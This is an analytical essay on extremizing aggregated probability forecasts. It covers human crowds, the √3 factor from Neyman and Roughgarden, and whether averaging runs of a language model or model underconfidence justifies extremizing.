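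Comparing a crowd's mean with its median is a way to separate the two effects. If the mean needs extremizing but the median does not, random error is the likely cause. If the median needs it too, something else must be keeping the forecasts moderate.

Underconfidence can also make a crowd's median forecast too low, even when nobody is missing information. If most people habitually report 80% when their own evidence supports 90%, the median will be below 90% too. A median that is too low can therefore show that random error is not the whole explanation, but it cannot distinguish a crowd whose evidence is scattered among its members from a crowd of underconfident people.

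### Teams of superforecasters

If missing information is the main reason for extremizing, the forecasts of people who share their evidence should need less extremizing. Satopää and colleagues report this pattern in the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Extremizing generally improved the project's average forecasts, but a superforecaster team's average often needed little or none. The superforecasters knew a lot and worked in groups, so each forecast already reflected most of what the team knew.

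They also report that forecasters who rated their own expertise more highly seemed to need less extremizing, and they take this as support for the model. But greater knowledge alone would have the opposite effect. In the table above, the combined forecast becomes more extreme when each forecaster has seen more of the pool and the fraction in common stays the same. Experts need less extremizing only if they largely know the same things, which is plausible, but self-ratings don't measure how much knowledge forecasters share.

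Teamwork might also have reduced random error, since teammates can catch each other's mistakes. The result for the teams therefore fits the missing-information account but doesn't rule out the random-error account.

Extremizing can improve superforecasters' forecasts too. Satopää and colleagues tested their model on the forecasts of 44 superforecasters for 123 events. For each event, they estimated the evidence and the overlap from the forecasts alone. The Brier score was 0.132 for the plain average, 0.128 for the average log odds and 0.123 for the model, which always extremizes the average probit score when the forecasts differ. The best coefficient for the superforecasters on ForecastBench was also well above 1.

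The improvement from 0.132 to 0.123 is encouraging but hard to interpret. Only 23 of the 123 events happened, so most forecasts were presumably below 50%, and the model mostly lowered them. If the superforecasters' probabilities were a little too high, lowering them would have improved the score even with no scattered evidence to combine.

### Where √3 comes from

In Satopää and colleagues' model, the coefficient depends on how much evidence the forecasters have and how much of it overlaps, but the person combining the forecasts often knows neither. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore looked for a fixed factor that would work reasonably well whatever the experts know. The √3 in the AIA Forecaster comes from their work.

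Some restriction on what the experts know is necessary for a formula to combine their forecasts well. Suppose two experts each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits differ. Neither bit alone helps predict the event, so both experts always say 50%, although together they could predict it with certainty. No formula can recover the answer from two forecasts of 50%.

Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming that the experts' pieces of evidence are *substitutes*, which means roughly that each new piece is worth less the more one already has. That condition is too weak, so they use a stricter version, called projective substitutes. It requires that, for any two groups of experts, the first group's predictions of what the second believes must not get worse on average when both groups learn the evidence of one further expert.

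The person combining the forecasts must also know the prior, which is the correct forecast before any expert has seen their evidence. The rule for n experts is then

combined forecast = prior + d · (average − prior)

with

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2)/(n² − n − 1)

| Number of experts | Factor d |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 1.72 |
| No limit | √3 ≈ 1.73 |

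For large n, the square root is close to √3 · n, so the numerator is close to √3 · n² and the fraction approaches √3. For the ten forecasts that the AIA Forecaster averages, the formula gives about 1.62, so √3 is slightly too high even if the theorem's assumptions hold.

The factor comes from a worst-case guarantee. Neyman and Roughgarden measure how much a combined forecast reduces expected squared error compared with the prior, as a share of the reduction possible with all the experts' evidence combined. With ten experts, plain averaging guarantees about 18% of that possible reduction, and extremizing by d guarantees about 23%. For two experts, they prove that no other method can guarantee more than theirs. Whether this holds for larger groups is an open question, so the theorem does not establish √3 as the best possible factor.

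Two extreme cases show why the factor has to be a compromise. In both, ten experts forecast the sum of ten numbers that are each zero on average, and each expert sees a different number. If the numbers are independent, the correct forecast is ten times the average of the experts' forecasts. If the numbers are all the same, every expert knows the answer and the average is already perfect.

| Factor | Share of possible improvement, independent evidence | Share of possible improvement, identical evidence |
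|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extremizing) | 19% | 100% |
| 1.62 | 30% | 61% |
| √3 | 32% | 46% |
| 10 | 100% | None; much worse than the prior |

If the experts all have the same evidence, extremizing by √3 loses more than half of what they know. The factor protects someone who cannot tell how much the evidence overlaps, but it is a poor choice for someone who knows that the overlap is nearly complete. It therefore matters whether ten runs of one model contain different information.

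Neyman and Roughgarden say that their factor agrees with Satopää and Ungar's empirical results, presumably the factors of 1.70 and 1.44 for concrete. The agreement is reassuring, but the simulation's factor was 5.01, so the best value can be far from √3.

### Away from the prior or away from 50%?

The theorem and the bots use the same number in different formulas. Neyman and Roughgarden multiply the distance between the average forecast and a known prior by it. Bots multiply the log odds by it, which moves a forecast away from 50% whatever the prior is. Neyman and Roughgarden study forecasts of quantities in general, and they say that methods designed for probabilities are outside their setting.

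The theorem's rule can push a probability past 100%. Log odds avoid this, but the theorem's guarantee does not carry over to them.

Replacing the prior with 50% is more serious, because it can reverse the direction of the adjustment. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have on balance found evidence for rain. Combining their evidence should raise the forecast further, but a bot's formula lowers it because 30% is below 50%.

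With a factor of √3, the rules compare as follows:

| Prior | Average forecast | Distance from the prior × √3 | Log odds relative to 50% × √3 | Log odds relative to the prior × √3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 119% | 98% | 98% |
| 20% | 30% | 37% | 19% | 39% |
| 20% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 6% |

The last column uses Platt scaling with the intercept that leaves the prior unchanged. In every row, this moves the average in the direction given by the theorem. The usual bot formula moves it in the wrong direction whenever the average lies between the prior and 50%.

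The relevant prior is the forecast that everyone would make from their shared evidence, not simply the frequency of similar events. Suppose the two experts with the coin first watch ten flips together, and eight land heads. Both would now say 9/12, or 75%. Each then sees one private flip, and both land tails. Each expert now says 9/13, or 69%, while someone who had seen all twelve flips would say 9/14, or 64%.

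Both forecasts are above 50%, but the correct combined forecast is closer to 50% than either of them. Multiplying the log odds by √3 would instead give 80%. The experts' private evidence lowers the probability from 75%, but a formula that starts from 50% counts their shared public evidence as ten flips' worth of private support.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, study forecasters with this mixture of shared and private evidence. They ask when to extremize an average and when to "anti-extremize" it, or make it more moderate. In the example of the twelve flips, the average should be made more moderate, even though both experts are perfectly calibrated.

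On many real questions, forecasters share substantial evidence. If they have all seen a prediction market put an event at 80%, then 80% is closer to the relevant prior than 50% is. An average forecast of 75% would then be a reason to go below 75%.

### Objections and replies

The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the extremizing coefficient is an extra free parameter. Fixing it at √3 avoids tuning it, but Neyman and Roughgarden derived their factor for people who know the prior and whose evidence satisfies the substitutes condition, so using √3 elsewhere still needs testing.

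Extremizing can also backfire when the whole group starts from a false prior. Suppose every coin is fair, but the experts believe that all biases are equally likely. After seeing heads, each says 2/3 when the right answer is 1/2, and extremizing to 3/4 makes the error worse. The theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that the experts reason from a correct common prior.

A coefficient fitted to past questions offers some protection. If the experts make the same mistake on many coins, the fitted value will fall below 1 and move their forecasts toward 50%. The coefficient can't help if the group's errors vary from one question to the next, because they have no consistent pattern to correct.

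A crowd can also stop being underconfident. On a website that displays the current average, a forecaster can see that others agree with her, infer that some of them have different evidence, and move her own forecast closer to 0 or 1. The individual forecasts then already include the information that extremizing was meant to add, and extremizing with a coefficient estimated from the crowd's earlier record would count it twice. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that the coefficient should fall as people share more information. Evidence for extremizing one crowd can therefore go out of date, and it may not apply to another crowd.

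The hardest practical difficulty is that the prior is unknown. Some methods estimate it by asking each person for a forecast and a prediction of the others' average forecast. In the example with ten public flips, an expert whose private flip landed tails forecasts 69.2%. She thinks there is a 69.2% chance that the other expert saw heads and will forecast 76.9%. If the other expert saw tails, she expects a forecast of 69.2%. Her prediction of the other's forecast is therefore 74.6%.

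An expert who saw heads says 76.9% and by the same reasoning predicts 75.1% for the other. Each expert's prediction lies between their own forecast and the shared prior. If we plot predictions against forecasts and draw a straight line through the two points, the prediction equals the forecast at exactly 75%, which is the prior. We can now move the average away from the prior in the right direction.

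If both experts saw tails, their answers are identical and don't determine a line. But each expects the other's forecast to be higher, which suggests that the prior is above 69% and that the combined forecast should be below that. The method requires people to reason well about what others know. It also recovers only the group's shared prior, and if that prior is wrong, moving away from it can still make the forecast worse.

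## Does averaging runs of one model pull forecasts toward 50%?

Averaging runs of one model pulls forecasts toward 50%, but only slightly. If the AIA Forecaster's runs centre on 70%, their average is about 69.6%, and extremizing with a coefficient of 1.02 would undo the difference. The AIA Forecaster uses a coefficient of √3, which turns 70% into 81%.

Averaging could make a forecast too moderate for two reasons. The runs may have different evidence, as people in a crowd do, and averaging doesn't combine that evidence. Or the runs may differ only at random, in which case the effect comes solely from the arithmetic of averaging.

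### Do the runs have different evidence?

Some systems give every run the same evidence. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, collected research on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament and then had each of five models forecast three times from the same text. A model's three forecasts can still differ, because its words are chosen partly at random and the hardware does not repeat calculations exactly. But the information behind them overlaps completely, and in Satopää and colleagues' model of human crowds, the average then needs no extremizing.

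Agents that do their own searches, like those of the AIA Forecaster, can each have some evidence the others lack. Murphy describes five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The runs searched differently, and their forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One run's forecast rose to 65% after it found the US president's executive order on the name. At the end, it concluded that the site uses fixed map images, which take years to update, and it submitted 28%. The other four runs missed this. The five forecasts averaged 57%, and the event did not happen.

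Averaging lost most of what one run had inferred, as it can in a human crowd. Extremizing would not have recovered it, because the average was already above 50%, on the wrong side, and a factor of √3 would have raised it to 62%. The run reached its conclusion in a last step of reasoning, without a new search result. Runs that read identical documents could therefore differ in the same way if only one infers what a document implies.

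In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) used three agents running the same model and up to 30 documents for each of 375 prediction-market questions. In one condition, every agent read all the documents. In the other, all three read the more relevant half, and the rest were divided equally among them. The variance between the agents' forecasts was 1.7 times as high when the evidence was split. Agents that had read the same documents therefore still showed about 59% as much variance, which suggests that much of the disagreement between separately informed agents is random too.

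The agents with less evidence were no more cautious. In both conditions, forecasts were on average about 36 percentage points from 50%. The case for extremizing human crowds assumes that forecasters give moderate probabilities when they lack evidence, and these agents did not. Perhaps the missing documents mattered little, since every agent had the most relevant ones, or perhaps the model does not adjust its forecasts for evidence it lacks.

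Li and colleagues also argue that splitting the evidence makes the agents' errors less correlated, but they derive this from a formula and do not measure it. The formula assumes that agents with identical evidence make identical errors, and the paper's data contradict this.

Combining the separately informed forecasts did not improve accuracy, giving a Brier score of 0.206 against 0.201 for a single forecast from a simple prompt. The score fell to 0.178 after the agents read one another's reasoning, but only to 0.193 when the agents all had the same evidence. This fits the rationale for extremizing human forecasts, since discussion can pool evidence that averaging leaves divided among the forecasters.

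The method for combining the forecasts already extremizes a little. It averages log odds but weights each agent by the absolute value of its own log odds, so the most confident agents count most. Forecasts of 60% and 90% combine to 87%, compared with 79% for an ordinary log-odds average. Switching to equal weights worsened the final score from 0.178 to 0.196. However, the method leaves three forecasts of 80% at 80%, whereas under the theory for human crowds, they should move further from 50% if they were based on separate evidence.

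### Do different models make different errors?

Different models can have strongly correlated errors, even though separate training gives them more reason to differ than runs of one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) concludes that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are, in effect, "a single oracle with noise". Spiro tested the three models on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without search, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of two models, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome.

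That conclusion seems too strong, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who gave it a low probability errs in the same direction, whatever evidence they used. In the earlier example of two experts who see different coin flips, extremizing the average improves it, yet the correlation between their errors is 11/12, or about 0.92. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that one model's forecast adds no information to another's.

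Spiro's other figures support the opposite conclusion. The correlations, together with the models' Brier scores and average errors, imply that two models' forecasts typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points (root mean square). The average of all three models' forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with a mean of 0.175 for the individual models and 0.161 for the best one. Some of this gain may come from questions that had resolved before the models' training ended, if one model had learned the answer and another had not.

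Newer models that read the same research seem to disagree less. Aitchison and colleagues scored forecasts on a scale where 50% on every question earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b trained on forecasting questions gained about 2.7 points.

They also searched for the best team of five forecasts. Leaving out xAI's Grok 4, which ranked only third in individual accuracy, worsened the result by 1.7 points, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1. With only 113 questions and no confidence intervals, the exact figures are uncertain.

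The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports a similar contrast for discussion, which improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. There is therefore more reason to extremize an average over several models than an average over runs of one model. The case for extremizing would still depend on whether the models disagree because they draw on different information or because some of them are worse forecasters.

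### How random scatter moves the mean

Averaging can pull a forecast toward 50% even if no run has private evidence. In the earlier example, three people with the same evidence gave 67%, 90% and 98%, and their mean was 85%, below the middle forecast of 90%. The size of the effect depends on how widely the forecasts are spread.

Suppose the log odds of many runs on one question follow a normal distribution with centre l and standard deviation s. Their mean probability is then approximately

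σ(l / √(1 + πs²/8))

The approximation works because the sigmoid has nearly the same shape as the cumulative normal curve Φ, with σ(x) ≈ Φ(x · √(π/8)). Averaging Φ over normally distributed noise gives Φ with its input divided by √(1 + πs²/8).

The coefficient that undoes the averaging is this divisor, √(1 + πs²/8). It equals √3 when πs²/8 is 2, which makes s about 2.26.

That would be a very large scatter, and a worse problem for a bot than a mean that is too moderate. If the runs centred on 80%, about a third would fall below 30% or above 97%, and their mean would be 69%.

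The formula compares the mean of the runs with their median. The expected value of a randomly chosen run is also the mean, so the formula does not imply that an average is more moderate than a single random run. If the runs have a median of 80% and a mean of 69%, a builder who submits a single run also gets 69% on average, but with a lot of noise.

### How much do the runs scatter?

Few studies report the scatter between runs, but many report how much averaging improves the Brier score, and one can be worked out from the other. For k runs p₁, …, p_k on a question with outcome y, and their mean p̄,

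(p̄ − y)² = (1/k) · Σ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/k) · Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the runs minus their average squared distance from the mean. This is exact for every question, whatever the outcome. If v is the variance of the runs on a question, the last term is on average v · (1 − 1/k). Averaged over all questions, then,

Brier gain from averaging k runs = v · (1 − 1/k)

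Averaging five runs gives 80% of the possible gain, and averaging ten gives 90%. This matches Alur and colleagues' results on their prediction-market benchmark. When they resampled from 50 forecasts per question, the score improved sharply up to five runs and only modestly from five to 15.

On ForecastBench, one run of their system scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. Dividing the gain of 0.0042 by 0.9 gives a variance of 0.0047, or a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. They also report a score of 0.1199 without any aggregation, which would raise the standard deviation to about 8 points.

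Yuan and colleagues confirm that their unadjusted GPT-5.1 forecast was a single run, the first of ten. It scored 0.1517 and the average of the ten forecasts scored 0.1417, so the variance between runs is about 0.0111 and the standard deviation is 10.5 percentage points. This estimate is slightly rough because it uses the first run's score rather than the average of the ten runs' individual scores.

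The same study's data allow a second estimate that doesn't use outcomes. Yuan and colleagues also asked for the probability that each event would *not* happen. The two forecasts should add up to 100%, and the average squared deviation from this was 0.0468 for single runs and 0.0112 for ten-run means. Averaging ten runs removes 90% of the random part of the squared deviation and none of the systematic part. The random part for single runs must therefore be about 0.0396, which is 0.0198 for each of the two forecasts, or a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

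The higher figure may come mainly from the reversed questions. Their raw Brier score was 0.176, compared with 0.152 for the originals, so the model probably answered them less steadily. Taking all three estimates, these are the coefficients that would undo the averaging:

| Estimate | Standard deviation | Runs centred on 50% | Runs centred on 70% | Runs centred on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster (o3), from Brier scores | 0.068 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
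| GPT-5.1, from Brier scores | 0.105 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.1, from opposite questions | 0.141 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.25 |

The coefficient rises as the probability approaches 90% because the same scatter in probability is a larger scatter in log odds there. Near a probability p, a small change in log odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. The table uses the same standard deviation at every probability, but runs that centre on 90% probably scatter less than runs that centre on 50%, so the last column is probably too high.

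Murphy measured the scatter between runs on market questions, with the market price in the prompt. Five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average standard deviation of 9.4 points, and five of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash had 10.5. Both fell to about 3 points when the agent had to keep a written summary of its evidence and its current probability. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the same change raised the scatter slightly. A coefficient to correct for averaging would therefore have to change with the model and the prompt's layout, but on these figures it would always be small.

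### Could a few erratic questions explain the gain?

These estimates are averages over all questions, and the scatter may be concentrated in a few of them. Suppose the AIA Forecaster's runs agreed on 95% of the questions and all the variance came from the other 5%. The standard deviation on that 5% would be about 31 points. If the runs on those questions centred on 70%, correcting for the averaging would take a coefficient of almost 1.7, close to √3.

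But the other 95% would need no adjustment, and correcting the forecasts on the few erratic questions would achieve little. The mean forecast on those questions would be about 62% instead of 70%. Even if 70% were exactly right, moving the mean there would improve the Brier score by 0.0058 on those questions and by only 0.0003 overall. By comparison, extremizing improved the AIA Forecaster's score by 0.0049 to 0.0064.

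The median of a set of numbers is never more than one standard deviation from their mean, however the numbers are distributed. So if the median run were exactly right on every question, replacing the mean with the median would improve the average Brier score by at most the average variance, which is 0.0047. This limit is just below the smaller estimate of the gain, and reaching it would require a very odd distribution of runs on every question.

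A direct comparison suggests that the real effect is much smaller. As in human crowds, random error should pull the mean toward 50% but not the median. Alur and colleagues found that the median of ten runs scored 0.1138 and the mean 0.1140, a difference of about 3% or 4% of the gain from extremizing. Averaging log odds instead of probabilities should also remove most of the effect, and Murphy found that doing so brought only a small improvement.

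Averaging could pull forecasts further toward 50% in an ensemble whose runs vary more. Taking the median or averaging the log odds would correct this better than a fixed extremizing coefficient, because these methods change the forecast most where the runs disagree and not at all where they agree.

### What if every single run is calibrated?

So far the central run has been the standard of comparison. The averaging explanation can also assume instead that single runs are calibrated. The Ranjan–Gneiting theorem then implies that the mean of differing runs is too moderate, and the variance between runs shows by how much.

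Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let X be the forecast from a single run, and M the mean forecast over infinitely many runs on the same question.

1. Because X is calibrated, Cov(Y, X) = Var(X).
2. X equals M plus a random deviation with variance v, so Var(X) = Var(M) + v.
3. The random choices that make one run differ from another have no connection with the outcome, so Cov(Y, M) = Cov(Y, X).

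The slope of a regression of outcomes on M is Cov(Y, M)/Var(M), which gives

slope = (Var(M) + v)/Var(M) = 1 + v/Var(M)

The variance of a mean of k runs also includes the noise that averaging has not removed, so the slope is (Var(M) + v)/(Var(M) + v/k), which is 1 for a single run. This slope is the best factor by which to multiply the forecast's distance from the overall frequency of events, so it works like Neyman and Roughgarden's factor and not like a coefficient on the log odds.

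The derivation applies whether runs differ because of random error, private evidence that some of them found, or both. For ten experts who each see a different flip of a coin of unknown bias, v is twice Var(M), and the formula gives the correct multiplier, 2.5. Human crowds can need a lot of extremizing because their members' forecasts can vary more around the group's mean than that mean varies from question to question.

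Runs of one model are far from this. A calibrated forecaster's Brier score is μ(1 − μ) − Var(X), as given earlier. If 40% of the events happened, a score of 0.1182 for a single run implies that Var(X) is 0.122. Subtracting the variance between runs, 0.0047, leaves 0.117 for Var(M), so the slope is 1 + 0.0047/0.117, or 1.04. The ideal correction would move a 70% forecast to about 71% and improve the Brier score by about 0.0002.

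For GPT-5.1 the same calculation gives a slope of 1.14. These results don't depend much on the assumed frequency. Frequencies between 30% and 50% give slopes of 1.04 to 1.05 for the AIA Forecaster and 1.13 to 1.23 for GPT-5.1.

The mean of ten calibrated runs would need a factor of √3 only if the variance between runs were about 88% of Var(M). For the AIA Forecaster it is about 4%, which is too little for either random error or private evidence in calibrated runs to explain the gain from √3. If the ten-run mean really needs that much extremizing, the single runs must already be too moderate.

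### Why noisy runs can look overconfident

Random noise alone can make single runs appear overconfident while their mean appears underconfident. Suppose half of all events have a true probability of 80% and the other half 20%, and each run's log odds are equally likely to be 1.39 too high or 1.39 too low. Runs then forecast either 50% or 94% for the 80% events, and either 50% or 6% for the 20% events.

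Events given 94% in single runs happen only 80% of the time, so those runs are overconfident. Averaging many runs first gives the likelier events 72%, which is underconfident because they happen 80% of the time. The best coefficient is 0.5 for the runs at 94% and about 1.46 for the mean, although both come from the same forecasts.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu described this pattern in human judges in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994). Psychologists had reported overconfidence in some experiments and underconfidence in others. The paper showed that random error in a single set of judgments could produce both findings, depending on how the researcher grouped the judgments. When they are grouped by the probability the judge stated, the extreme ones are extreme partly by chance, so the events turn out to be less certain than the judge said. Averaging judgments grouped by the true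 probability instead gives a mean that is too close to 50%.

Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, compared averages over different people with averages over one person's repeated estimates. They predicted that an average of estimates that differ only by random error may be well calibrated, because averaging removes the noise that made the single estimates look overconfident. An average of estimates based on separate information should be very good at distinguishing events that happen from events that don't, but it can be too close to 50%. Runs of one model on identical evidence are more like one person's repeated estimates than like estimates from a crowd.

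On this view, the mean of many runs is calibrated and a single run needs moderating. If that were true of GPT-5.1 and 40% of the events happened, the best factor for a single run would be about 0.90. This could partly explain why √3 made its single runs worse, but if the mean needed a factor near √3, a difference of about 10% is too small to be the main reason.

Extremizing also changes the size of the noise. A coefficient of √3 triples the variance of small random errors near 50% and multiplies it by about 1.6 at 70%. At 90% it cuts the variance to about a sixth, because the extremized forecasts end up close together near 100%. When Yuan and colleagues extremized single runs, the squared mismatch between the forecasts for an event and its opposite grew by 61% overall.

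### Averaging one forecast over time

A similar effect can arise with only one forecaster. Some analyses average the forecasts that a person or bot made while a question was open. If evidence arrives gradually, this average mixes the current forecast with older ones based on less evidence.

In the earlier example of the coin of unknown bias, a forecaster says 50% before any flips, 67% after one head, and 75% after a second. Each forecast was correct when she made it, but their average is 64%, and after two heads the next flip lands heads 75% of the time. An analyst who collected such averages over many coins would find that the best multiplier for their distance from 50% is 1.67, which would make the forecaster look badly underconfident even though she never was.

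Extremizing the average would be a poor way to correct it. If the second flip lands tails, she returns to 50%, but the average of her three forecasts is 56%, and a multiplier of 1.67 would raise it to 59%. Using her latest forecast gives the right answer in both cases. Spiro describes Metaculus's community prediction as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, which avoids much of this problem. Anyone who fits a coefficient to a bot's record needs to check whether the record contains forecasts made at one moment or averages over the life of a question.

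### The comparison that would settle it

The best test is to fit the extremizing coefficient separately to single runs and to means of two, five and ten runs, using one model and one set of questions. If forecasts need extremizing because of averaging, the coefficient should be near 1 for single runs and rise towards the value that works for the ensemble as more runs are averaged. If each run is already too moderate, the coefficient should be well above 1 for single runs and rise only a little.

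The slope formula predicts how much averaging would contribute. If single runs are calibrated and 40% of events happen, the best factors are:

| Forecast | AIA Forecaster (o3) | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean of 2 runs | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Mean of 5 runs | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Mean of 10 runs | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Mean of very many runs | 1.04 | 1.14 |

Fitted coefficients on the log odds would not match these factors exactly, but they should rise similarly. Most of the increase should come by the fifth run, as with the Brier gain. Repeating the fit with medians, or with averages of log odds, would show how much of the increase is due to the arithmetic of averaging probabilities.

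None of the studies of these systems reports this comparison. Alur and colleagues give a best coefficient of 2.27 for their system's combined forecasts but none for single runs. Yuan and colleagues applied a coefficient of √3 to single runs of GPT-5.1, but they do not report its effect on the ten-run mean and did not fit a coefficient to either. Both groups already have the necessary forecasts, with 50 runs per question on the prediction-market benchmark and ten per question for GPT-5.1.

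## Are language models underconfident forecasters?

Some language models are underconfident on some sets of questions, but there is no good evidence that language models are underconfident in general. The clearest case is the AIA Forecaster, whose forecasts on ForecastBench seem to have been too close to 50%, both above and below it. In other systems, the main error may be a bias toward Yes or No, which extremizing can hide or make worse.

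### Models that lower their own estimates

Alur and colleagues write that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", and they give two passages of o3's reasoning as examples.

One question, posed as of 21 July 2024, was whether Wikipedia would still list César Cielo as the world record holder in the 50-metre freestyle on 20 August. The model noted that the record had stood for 14 years and calculated a weekly risk of about 0.13% that it would be broken. It then listed reasons for caution: swimmers tend to break records at major meets, the pool in Paris was about to open for training, and something might go wrong with the Wikipedia page. It lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% to hedge against these unknowns, but the record survived.

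Not all of the gap between 99% and 97% is hedging. The question covered about four weeks, over which the historical rate implies a survival chance of 99.4%. Those weeks also included the Paris Olympics, so a higher risk than usual was reasonable. Only the last step, from 98% to 97%, is plainly a hedge, and a coefficient of 1.12 would undo it. Undoing the corresponding step in the bond question, from 62% to 60%, would require a coefficient of 1.21. A coefficient of √3 turns 97% into 99.8%, which is more confident than the historical rate justifies.

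The bond forecast may not have been too cautious. The model lowered its estimate partly because markets had already priced in some of the good news. If the 61% base rate it found was right, its answer was almost exactly right too, and extremizing it would worsen the expected Brier score by about 0.003.

Alur and colleagues also describe a much larger distortion, in which a model forecasts 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. Correcting it would take a coefficient of about 4.3. The coefficient that scored best on their benchmark was 2.27, which raises 60% only to 72%, so the typical distortion must have been much smaller than in this example.

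Extremizing improved the scores of the system's middling forecasts on both sides of 50%, so those above 50% were probably too low and those below 50% too high, which is underconfidence in the strict sense. These scores are better evidence than the two passages, because two passages can't show how common hedging is and the paper does not count the runs that contain it.

Halawi and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that their system hedged because of its safety training. In the same year, Metaculus found that professional forecasters gave probabilities closer to 0% and 100% than bots did. This does not by itself show that the bots hedged, because forecasters who know more should give more extreme probabilities. The bots could have been perfectly calibrated but less well informed.

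### Could training on human feedback cause hedging?

Alur and colleagues think hedging likely comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage of training, people compare a model's answers, and training makes answers like the ones they prefer more common. The explanation is plausible, but Alur and colleagues do not test it.

Raters usually can't know whether a forecast will come true, so they may judge partly by how it sounds. Suppose the reward for stating a probability p, when the outcome is o, is

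−(p − o)² − k(p − ½)²

The first term is the Brier score with its sign reversed, and the second is a penalty for sounding sure. If the event's true probability is q, the expected reward is highest at

p = (q + k/2)/(1 + k)

This divides the forecast's distance from 50% by 1 + k. With k = 0.5, the best answer is 70% when the true probability is 80%, and 30% when it is 20%. Extremizing the forecast would roughly reverse this.

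But raters may like answers that sound sure, which would make k negative. With k = −0.25, the best answer is 90% when the true probability is 80%. Feedback training could therefore cause underconfidence or overconfidence, depending on what raters reward.

Research on question answering, by contrast, has mostly found overconfidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) briefly review that work in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* and note that alignment training tends to leave models overconfident that their answers are correct. Raters might reward confidence in factual answers and caution in forecasts, in which case alignment training could explain both findings.

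Question answering also differs from forecasting in that the model rates an answer it chose itself. A mistake that makes a wrong answer look right will often also make the model more confident in it. In forecasting, someone else chooses the event, so this effect should be weaker.

Overconfidence in question answering therefore makes the feedback explanation harder to test, but doesn't refute it. If feedback training can push probabilities either way, we can't identify the cause of a model's hedging just by observing that it hedges. We would need to compare the same model's forecasts before and after the training.

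Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging, and that statistical corrections worked more reliably. One possible explanation is that training built in a habit that instructions can't easily override. Another is that the model lacked information about how predictable the events were, which an instruction to be bolder would not supply.

### Too moderate, or tilted toward Yes?

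Platt scaling uses a slope above 1 to correct forecasts that are too close to 50%, and an intercept to correct forecasts that are all too high or all too low. The two errors are easy to confuse. If most questions resolve No and most forecasts are below 50%, extremizing lowers most of the forecasts, so it can improve the score of a bot that is merely biased toward Yes.

Suppose a bot's log odds are too high by 0.8 on every question, and it makes only three different forecasts:

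| Stated probability | Share of questions | Events that happen | After multiplying log odds by √3 | After subtracting 0.8 from log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 30% | 23% | 33% | 23% |
| 70% | 10% | 51% | 81% | 51% |

The stated probabilities have a Brier score of 0.150. Extremizing with √3 lowers it to 0.145, an improvement of about 0.006, about as large as the AIA Forecaster's. But this bot isn't too moderate. Its 70% forecasts are already much too high, and extremizing makes them worse. The score improves only because there are nine times as many forecasts below 50% as above it. Subtracting 0.8 from the log odds lowers the score to 0.132.

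The best slope for these forecasts, fitted without an intercept, is about 1.5. Suppose every question is rewritten so that Yes becomes No, and the bot is equally biased toward Yes on the new versions. The new events happen 90%, 77% and 49% of the time, and the bot gives them 95%, 88% and 68%. The best slope without an intercept is now about 0.66. The bot has the same bias in both cases, but it looks underconfident with the original wording and overconfident with the new one. Fitting a slope and an intercept together gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.8 for both wordings.

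Fitting only an intercept can also go wrong. Suppose the bot really is too moderate, so that events it forecasts at 20%, 40% and 70% happen 8%, 33% and 81% of the time. Most of its forecasts are still below 50% and too high, so the best intercept is negative. But a negative intercept also lowers the 70% forecasts, which should rise.

Alur and colleagues used a slope without an intercept, so we can't tell from the overall improvement whether the system was underconfident, biased toward Yes, or both. The improvement for forecasts between 60% and 80% is rough evidence of underconfidence, because extremizing should have made those forecasts worse if the system had only been biased toward Yes. The GPT-5.1 results described earlier look more like those of the biased bot.

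### Different questions need different corrections

Murphy says that his model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of statistical series. A single coefficient could not correct both errors, because they run in opposite directions.

The remark is weaker evidence about language models than it appears. In the main version of Murphy's system, a simple statistical method answers the DBnomics questions, using similar stretches in the past to calculate the probability. Murphy chose this method because he found that language models had trouble with seasonal data such as temperatures. The underconfidence on those questions therefore seems to come from the statistical method. A language model did make the Polymarket forecasts, but its prompt included the market price.

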